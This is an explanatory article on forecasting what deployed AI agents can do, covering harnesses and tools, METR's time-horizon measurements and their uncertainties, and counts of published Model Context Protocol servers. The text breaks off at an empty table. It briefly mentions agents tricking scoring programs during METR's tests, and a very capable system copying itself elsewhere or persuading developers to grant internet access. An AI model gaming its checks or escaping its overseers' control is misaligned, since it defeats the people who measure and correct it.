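# Forecasting what deployed AI agents can do from trends in models and trends in tools

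## What deployed agent capability is

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, works through a task in steps and acts on other software. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and process documents. What an agent can do depends on how good its model is, which files and services people have connected to it, and which changes it may make without a person's approval.

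What a model can do depends on the tools it has, even when its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how it responds to an input, stay the same. For example, a manager might want to move Tuesday's meeting with a client to a day when everyone is free. With no tools, the model can only return text, so it can draft an email for the manager to send. In a code sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run programs, keep files and install software, it can also write and run a program that finds a shared free hour, provided the manager uploads everyone's calendar. With a company account that gives it access to the office email, shared calendar and customer database, it can look up the client's address, read the calendars, send the email and change the calendar entry.

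Access to a computer can raise or lower a model's score by ten percentage points or more, even when the model itself doesn't change. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, tested seven models with and without a sandbox, and with no further training, on problems from six domains, including mathematics, chemistry and biomedicine. The sandbox had only a command line, a file editor, Python with the usual scientific libraries, and an internet connection. With the sandbox, OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics but fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fell from 46.0% to 32.5% in mathematics.

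### How a model comes to act

A model on its own takes text in, puts text out and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A harness supplies both. In the broad sense, it is the software around a model that runs its action loop, manages its context (the text the model receives on each call) and passes on its tool calls. Hugging Face also gives a narrower sense, in which "harness" means only the part that executes, while "scaffolding" means the prompts and tool descriptions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "scaffold" for the software that gives the model access to tools and services. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms.

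A harness can greatly affect an agent's performance even when it doesn't give the model access to any new outside system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% in the first harness and 96.7% in the second. As Anthropic points out, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

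Through the harness a model can also use tools. A tool is a function that an agent can call to read data, analyse it or change something outside the model. The model never runs the function itself. Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, sets out the sequence:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a list of tools and the form that each tool's inputs must take.
2. The model replies with a structured request, which holds the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
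3. The harness runs the operation, say a database query, and adds the result to the conversation. (For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's own servers do this.)
4. The model continues from the result, and the cycle repeats until it returns a final answer or the run stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

A model without an email tool can therefore write "I have sent the message", but it cannot send one.

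An integration is a working, authorised connection between an agent and a particular service or data source. A calendar tool in a public code library becomes an integration only when someone installs it, links it to a real calendar and lets the agent read or edit that calendar. In November 2024, Anthropic argued in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that isolation from data was holding back even the most sophisticated models, because every new data source needed its own custom connection. To address this, it introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to AI agents. A service's developer writes an MCP server, a small program that packages one or more tools, and any agent that follows the standard can use it. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now looks after the standard, according to TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise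 AI*.

A standard way to connect agents to tools does not settle which agents may use them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports in its notes on the July 2026 version that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. Two companies with the same model, harness and published MCP servers can therefore have agents that differ widely in what they can do, because only one company has granted the permissions.

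### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

"What can this system do?" is an ambiguous question, and Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, split it up. (Their organisation, Apollo Research, published the framework in November 2023 as a guide for people who audit AI systems.) They begin with affordances, the resources and opportunities for acting on the world that are available to a system, such as a connection to the internet. They then define three sets of behaviour:

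- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, in its present surroundings, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.

If a system has the ability to browse the web but no internet connection, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, might fail to add two six-digit numbers, which would put that task outside its contextual capabilities. But if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator page and use it to get the sum, which makes six-digit addition a reachable capability.

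Models have since done the same with much less common tools. Cheng and colleagues describe a chemistry problem in which a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone, in a sandbox with no software for turning names into structures. The model tried one package, which failed to load. It then installed the Java runtime, found and installed a program called OPSIN, and was converting the names by its eighteenth turn.

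The following notation, which is not in the original, makes the relations exact. B(s, a) is the set of behaviours that system s can exhibit with affordances a, and a₀ is the affordances it has now.

- Contextual capabilities: B(s, a₀).
- Reachable capabilities: the union of B(s, a) over every a that s can get to from a₀, including a₀ itself.
- Absolute capabilities: the union of B(s, a) over every possible a.

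Connecting a new tool enlarges the set a₀ and can enlarge the contextual and reachable sets. The absolute set doesn't change, because it is already a union over every possible a. Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and available affordances orthogonal in this sense, since either can change without the other. A trained model in storage keeps all its absolute capabilities but can do nothing until someone loads it. A model training on a fixed body of text gains absolute capabilities while its affordances stay close to nil.

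The claim is hard to dispute given the definitions, but it doesn't show that absolute capabilities and affordances change independently over time, as a forecaster would like to assume. Sharkey and colleagues expect the two to be correlated at high levels of capability, because thieves have more reason to steal a very capable system, and such a system may be able to copy itself elsewhere or persuade its developers to give it internet access. They also count prompts and retrieval databases (stores of text the model can search) as parts of the system, so changing either can alter absolute capabilities. Plugins often come with prompts that teach the model to use them, so installing one changes the affordances and, slightly, the system.

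Training also makes a model's competence depend partly on which tools it is given. Anthropic publishes standard definitions for a few common tools, such as a command line and a text editor, and has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with those exact definitions. Claude calls these tools more reliably than a custom tool that does the same job.

The argument that more affordances can only enlarge the contextual set assumes that a system is free to ignore a new tool. GPT-5 could have ignored the sandbox and answered the biomedical questions as before, yet its score fell by 6.8 points. The share of tasks a system gets right, which is what forecasts predict, may therefore fall even when the set of things it could do grows.

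### Autonomy, goals and the action space

Apollo's framework treats affordances as one broad category. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of published agent tools, describes an agent by three properties and ties each to a different part of the system.

Autonomy is the ability to carry out a task without outside direction, and it depends on how the agent is configured. Voice assistants such as Siri return to the user at most steps, whereas Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can take many steps from a single prompt. Goal complexity is the ability to break a high-level aim into parts and pursue them over a long period. It depends on the underlying model, how much text the model can process at once, and the agent's memory system. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take in the world, and it depends on the agent's tools. ChatGPT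 can access a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Google Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code tool with access tokens.

In the client meeting example, a better model would raise goal complexity by handling awkward cases, such as a meeting that depends on two others, with fewer mistakes. The company account enlarged the action space. Autonomy covers whether the agent may send the email without a click from the manager, and its settings can be quite fine-grained. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool can pause mid-call for the user to answer a question. A product head at the database company Supabase, quoted by the MCP project, plans to use this to have a person confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before the tool acts.

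Progress in models mainly bears on goal complexity. Administrators and users decide much of the rest.

### The quantity to forecast

Deployed capability is the share of a stated set of real tasks that agents in actual use could complete, given the access they have. The definition requires a stated set of tasks because an agent that can finish most of a programmer's tickets may finish few of a bookkeeper's tasks. "In actual use" means the agents that organisations and individuals run, with the permissions those agents have. It excludes demonstrations in which an engineer has connected everything beforehand.

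"Could complete" needs a standard of success, which should cover both the actual result and consistency. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. As for consistency, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), if the attempts are independent. Reid and colleagues argue that in many settings this sort of reliability matters more than success under given conditions. A figure for deployed capability should therefore include a required success rate.

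Suppose a clerk's job consists of ten tasks. A model can do eight of them when it has every tool and permission it needs, but the company's agent has full access for only five. Deployed capability is then at most 50%, because the agent cannot finish a task it has no access to. It is at least 30%, because the model can't do two of the ten tasks, which leaves at least three of the five accessible tasks that it can do. The exact figure depends on which tasks the model can do and the agent has access to. If the model improved from eight tasks to nine, the minimum would rise to 40% and the maximum would stay at 50%. Giving the original model access to two more tasks would raise the minimum to 50% and the maximum to 70%.

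Adoption, meaning how many people and organisations use agents and how much they use them, is a different quantity from deployed capability. Honeycomb, a monitoring service for engineers, reports in the same Model Context Protocol release that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This figure does not show what share of an engineer's tasks those agents could finish. Some evidence on adoption is also indirect. Stein uses downloads of tools as a stand-in for their use, and cannot observe whether anyone calls a tool after downloading it. Adoption and capability affect each other, since unreliable agents make people less willing to deploy them, as Reid and colleagues note, but they can still move in opposite directions. If agents spread to many cautious firms that let them read files but not change anything, adoption goes up while the average agent in use can complete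 a smaller share of the tasks.

Economic effect is even further removed from capability. It covers output, costs, wages and jobs. It depends on what the completed tasks are worth, what each run costs and how long people spend checking the work. If an agent can reconcile every invoice in a firm but staff still redo each one by hand, the firm saves nothing.

Developers already publish part of what a forecast of deployed capability needs. They test each new model and often state the conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, lists 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, "with tools", and 73.4% on Chartography, a test of reading charts, with "no tools". Neither label describes the access that a particular company gives its agents. Forecasters then extrapolate from such results, often using the time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which a fitted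 curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate. The tests behind these trends supply the tools each task needs and hold tools and permissions fixed while the models change. Outside the tests, people keep connecting agents to new systems or refusing to, and a forecast that extends only the model trend leaves out those decisions.

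## Measuring and extending the trend in model competence

Model competence is how well a model performs a task when it has every tool and permission the task needs. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure. Most benchmarks give the percentage of tasks a model solves, which makes it hard to compare results from different tests or to follow progress once models solve nearly everything. METR instead converts results into human working time, so a two-hour horizon refers to two hours of a person's work. The agent usually works several times faster on the tasks it completes.

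### From human working times to a curve

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes people about three seconds, finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. A scoring program checks the result.

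METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The original study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total, and researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked usable times.

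These people start each task without prior context. When METR had contractors fix issues in its code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but an employee who knows the project might finish it in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the agents are tested. Staff first try a new model on a small, separate set of tasks and choose a harness that suits it. They then run the agent six independent times on every task in the main set (the original study used about eight runs). Each run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and rescore them. Every run is counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score,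 METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of a task, p(t) is the predicted chance of success, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar problems, so that one large family doesn't dominate the fit.

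Solving the formula for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is one quarter.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, shows how to read such a curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The figures there also imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and so a slope of about 0.6. With those two numbers, the formula gives these success rates:

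| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It drops only ten percentage points between 12-hour and 24-hour tasks, so a user who wants an 80% success rate has to keep to tasks about a tenth as long as the model's 50% horizon.

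A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length tends to solve some of them consistently and fail others consistently. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Rerunning an agent on a task it has just failed therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

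### The trend over release dates

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

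The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for models, it would overestimate every model's horizon by a similar factor, and the estimated growth rate would hardly change.

Extending the trend takes one more formula. If the best horizon at date T₀ is h₀ and it doubles every d days, then at a later date T it will be

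h(T) = h₀ × 2^((T − T₀)/d)

The formula assumes that exponential growth continues. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, small changes in the data would move the curve's estimated upper limit by a large amount.

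The estimated doubling time, d, has changed with both the set of tasks and the starting year. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

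Most of the difference since 2023 came from the change in tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

These differences greatly affect a forecast. The horizon would have to double about six and a half times to grow from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to 167 hours, a month of human work. At 207 days per doubling, it would reach 167 hours in December 2028. At 131 days, it would do so in August 2027, and at 89 days, in November 2026.

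In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, recounts how she revised a forecast from early 2026 within months. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

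### The ceiling of the test

Her doubt about measurement was reasonable, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The set had no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

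Near the ceiling of the task suite, failures on very short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts nearly certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. With few long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

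The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimates for the others. By its analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because tasks whose lengths are overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

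The choice of tasks matters even more. METR considers it the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing a few machine learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

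The doubling time is much more robust than the time horizons of individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. The recorded times would then understate the length of those tasks in particular, which could change the doubling time as well.

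### Equal multiples and unequal steps

On METR's chart, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. That reading assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, which can bend but never fall, and which is the same for every AI model. In the simpler of their two versions,

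log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α stands for the ability of a particular AI model and β is now the same for all of them. If f is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a shared slope.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI models. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon most of the way from 2 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

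To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back about a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the held-back tasks. Their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

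*BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people from how well models do on them, reports that a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time fits METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81 (the line accounts for 81% of the variation). This doesn't rule out a flat stretch in the middle, because the tasks run from about a second to 30 hours, and a line can fit that whole range well even if part of it is flat. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well overall. When they rescaled their ability scores, α, to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² of 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to track the models' ability well, even though its labels in minutes are misleading for part of the range.

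Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect the nearly straight line to continue for longer tasks. It could flatten again, or steepen, beyond 30 hours.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such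 as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, between the two recent rates from Time Horizon 1.1 (131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024). The update therefore supports the faster rate of recent years over the original seven months, but the reported rate alone is not evidence that growth has accelerated further.

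The models did much worse where success depends on judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America points to a likely reason. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when nobody can define success clearly or confirm it quickly, as in choosing a new direction for research.

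Time horizons become harder to interpret as they reach weeks. METR wants tasks in which each step depends on what came before, such as debugging a complex system. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Cotra points out that this condition gets harder to meet as tasks get longer. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts, and large projects almost always work that way. If agents could divide up work as well as people do, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size, and a longer horizon would add little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that written tickets don't capture. One of her colleagues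 has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need.

### What the method holds constant

METR keeps five things the same, or nearly so, when it compares models on one version of its test.

- The task set: each model attempts the same tasks, with the same human times attached.
- The tools: the test environment supplies what each task requires. The people whom METR times generally get the same instructions and affordances as the agents.
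- The permissions: the tasks are self-contained, so an agent doesn't have to wait for an administrator to open an account or for a manager to approve a change.
- The scoring: the same program and the same pass mark apply to every model.
- The absence of a human partner: the agent receives written instructions and works alone until the run ends.

METR chooses a harness for each model, sometimes a general-purpose one and sometimes a developer's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It has studied separately how much that choice matters.

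## Measuring the growth of tools that agents can use

Researchers count the tools that developers make public, because METR's tests can't show which tools deployed agents have and companies rarely list the systems they have connected to their agents. Most of these counts cover MCP servers, because developers post them on open websites with dates and often download figures.

### Stein's count of public tools

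The widest published count is Stein's UK AI Security Institute study of agent tools, which covers 177,436 tools from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein drew on two main sources. One was GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code in project folders called repositories. Stein searched it for repositories that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, a kind of public bookmark. The other was Smithery, a marketplace for MCP servers. These sources and two published lists of servers gave 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and projects without stars, Stein had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the documentation and discard anything that wasn't a real server with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers, with an average of about nine tools each.

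The study dates each tool by its server's creation date and reads each server's documentation only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones. If a developer started a server in January 2025 and added a tool to it in September, the study counts that tool under January. This inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower than it was. The study also misses servers that were deleted before it read their documentation, which has the opposite effect.

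The same model then sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data (e.g. by searching for concert tickets); reasoning tools, which analyse data; and action tools, which change something outside the model (e.g. by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency). The model also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs. It chose from 18,796 tasks by first picking one of 12 broad domains, then a cluster within that domain, then a single task.

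To check the labels, Stein had 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning label 100 tools or servers each, without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool is for perception, reasoning or action, and 78% of the time on a server's broad domain. They agreed 72% of the time on whether a server is general-purpose, like a web browser, or tied to one service, which is only modestly better than chance. The main results use domains because labels for single O\*NET tasks are less reliable.

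The use of servers is harder to observe than their publication. Many developers distribute their servers as packages through npm and PyPI, the standard download sites for JavaScript and Python code, which publish download counts. Stein could match 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to these counts. A download shows only that someone, or some automated process, installed the server. Servers that run on a provider's own computers and the ready-made connectors inside products such as Claude need no download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

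Between January 2025 and February 2026, the total number of published tools grew from 4,888 to 177,436, and monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million. Thirteen servers, 1% of those on npm, accounted for 79% of npm downloads, so the popularity of a few packages largely determines the download trend.

### What the new tools do

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the recent growth came from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

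Stein calculates these shares by counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, which is a strong assumption. If a server has 20 tools that change files and 10 that read them, each download adds 20 uses to the action total, even if the user only reads files. The 65% is therefore best understood as a share of what people installed, not of what their agents did. Counting published tools requires no such assumption, and 36% of those are action tools and 51% are perception tools.

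Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The download figure probably overstates how dominant software is, because programmers are the most likely to install a package by hand. On Smithery, whose usage figures include remotely hosted servers, software's share was about 80%. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads.

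Of the O\*NET tasks, 2,060 (about 11% of the database) had at least one matching tool, and 766 had ten or more. Counting matched tasks comes closer to measuring deployed capability than counting tools does, because it refers to a stated set of tasks. However, it relies on the least reliable labels in the study, which assigns each tool to only one task, even a browser tool that could help with hundreds. A match can also cover just a small part of a job. In high-stakes occupations, tools typically support the less consequential steps. For instance, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

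The number of servers that can handle payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein singles out finance as an area where potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast, but payment servers grew at roughly the same rate as the total number of tools, which rose 36-fold over the same months.

AI also wrote more of the code. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. The signs include a coding agent listed as co-author and a configuration file for one. This is likely an undercount, since code copied from a chat window leaves no such trace. Cheaper publishing makes server counts harder to compare over time. A developer who had to spend a week on a server in early 2025 probably had a use for it, whereas one who can generate a server in an afternoon may publish it and forget it. (It could also speed up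 the trend itself, if agents go on to use the tools that agents write.)

### A flat stretch and a surge

Repository counts give a different picture of 2025. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub on 14 June 2026 for 24 variants of the protocol's name and found 148,919 distinct repositories. They removed those that were empty, had no code or had seen no activity since the start of 2025. They then kept only repositories with at least three stars, at least three contributors or at least 50 commits (saved changes to the code), which removed 98,408 and left 33,319. Two of the researchers inspected a random sample of 380 and judged 96.8% to be genuine projects.

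The number of new repositories per month rose from 1,163 in February 2025 to 2,144 in April. For the rest of the year it stayed between about 1,190 and 1,800, with no clear upward trend. It rose to 1,918 in January 2026 and 4,026 in March, then fell by about 15% a month.

The fall may be an artefact of the filter. A repository from April 2025 had 14 months to collect three stars before the search, while one from May 2026 had a few weeks. Some of the recent repositories that the filter removed would have passed it by the end of the year. Chidambaram and colleagues say that they can't separate this effect from a real decline without a later search. The effect also makes the surge more credible, because the repositories of March 2026 outnumbered those of 2025 despite having less time to qualify.

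More repositories do not always mean a wider range of tools. In the same data, 67 accounts had published at least ten repositories each, and the most prolific had 295, which appear to come from a template. One topic, compliance with the EU's AI Act, went from 3 repositories before January 2026 to 307 after it, which was the largest part of the growth among the smaller topics.

### Empty listings and partial coverage

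Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected server listings from six marketplaces between July and September 2025. The marketplaces listed 47,426 servers in total, but many appeared in more than one, and merging the duplicates left 16,950. The researchers then removed 8,890 of these, just over half, because they were empty placeholders, untouched copies of other projects, abandoned work or boilerplate. The remaining 8,060 servers and 341 client programs made up the final set of 8,401 projects. Adding up the marketplaces' totals would have overstated the number of usable servers almost sixfold.

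Their filter can exclude good servers and keep abandoned ones. In a manual check of 500 entries, it was 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers. It counts having fewer than five source files as a sign of low value, although a good server can fit in a single file. It also counts a last commit more than 12 months old as a sign of abandonment, but MCP was less than ten months old when the collection ended. That rule could only catch projects that predated MCP, so it would have missed servers that developers built for the protocol and then dropped.

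Growth also differed between marketplaces. Over those weeks MCP.so, the largest, had almost stopped growing, while MCP Market kept growing. MCP Market also had the lowest share of valid entries, at 26%.

Even a working server gives an agent only part of a service. Most online services have an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other programs can call, such as "create a ticket" or "list all invoices". *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 official servers, nearly all of them in full, and found that 89% relied at least partly on such an API. For 42 of them, the company had also published a machine-readable list of every operation in the API. The researchers matched tools to operations by hand for ten servers and used a language model for the others. On the hand-matched set, the model found 84% of the right operations for a typical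 tool, so the servers may cover slightly more of their APIs than the paper reports.

The median server exposed 19% of the operations in its company's API. The mean was 32%, because a few servers exposed nearly everything. The size of the API made the biggest difference. The median was 68% for APIs with up to 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. GitHub's API, for example, has over 600 operations, while its official server had 51 tools.

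Technical difficulty doesn't explain most of the gap. Mastouri and colleagues built a program that turns every operation in an API's published list into a tool. Of the 2,190 generated tools they tried, 76% worked, rising to 94% after the program repaired errors in the lists. But developers have a good reason to leave operations out, because models choose the wrong tool more often when more are available. In tests the paper cites, this reduced performance by between 7% and 85%.

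An agent with 19% coverage of a service may be able to do more than 19% of the work people do there, or less, because people use some operations every day and others never. The kinds of operations covered matter more than the overall percentage. On average, servers exposed 38% of the operations that read data, 28% of those that create or change it, and 20% of those that delete it. An agent using such a server may be able to find a wrong address in a customer database but have no tool to correct it.

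This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rise of action tools in Stein's download data, because the two studies largely cover different tools. In Stein's data, 94% of general-purpose downloads involved action, while 95% of the perception tools downloaded were for a particular service. Agents are gaining the ability to act mainly through browsers and command lines, while official servers for individual services still offer more tools for reading than for acting.

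A server's offerings can also change after it is counted. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the protocol's official registry in August 2026. Among servers with more than one version, 51% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 4% had redirected their connection to a different host under the same name.

### Doubling times compared

A doubling time puts these series on one scale. If a quantity grows from a to b over m months, and the growth is exponential, the doubling time is

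d = m × ln 2 / ln(b / a)

In Stein's data, the number of tools grew from 4,888 to 177,436 in 13 months, a factor of about 36. That is 5.2 doublings, or one every 2.5 months. Downloads grew by a factor of 175 over the same period, which is one doubling every 1.7 months.

Three later series supplement these. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports two complete counts of the official registry, taken 39 days apart in July and August 2026. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's figures for the software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries programmers use to build MCP servers and the programs that connect to them. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) gives the growth in calls to MCP tools by ChatGPT users, which measures use directly.

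| Indicator | Period | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
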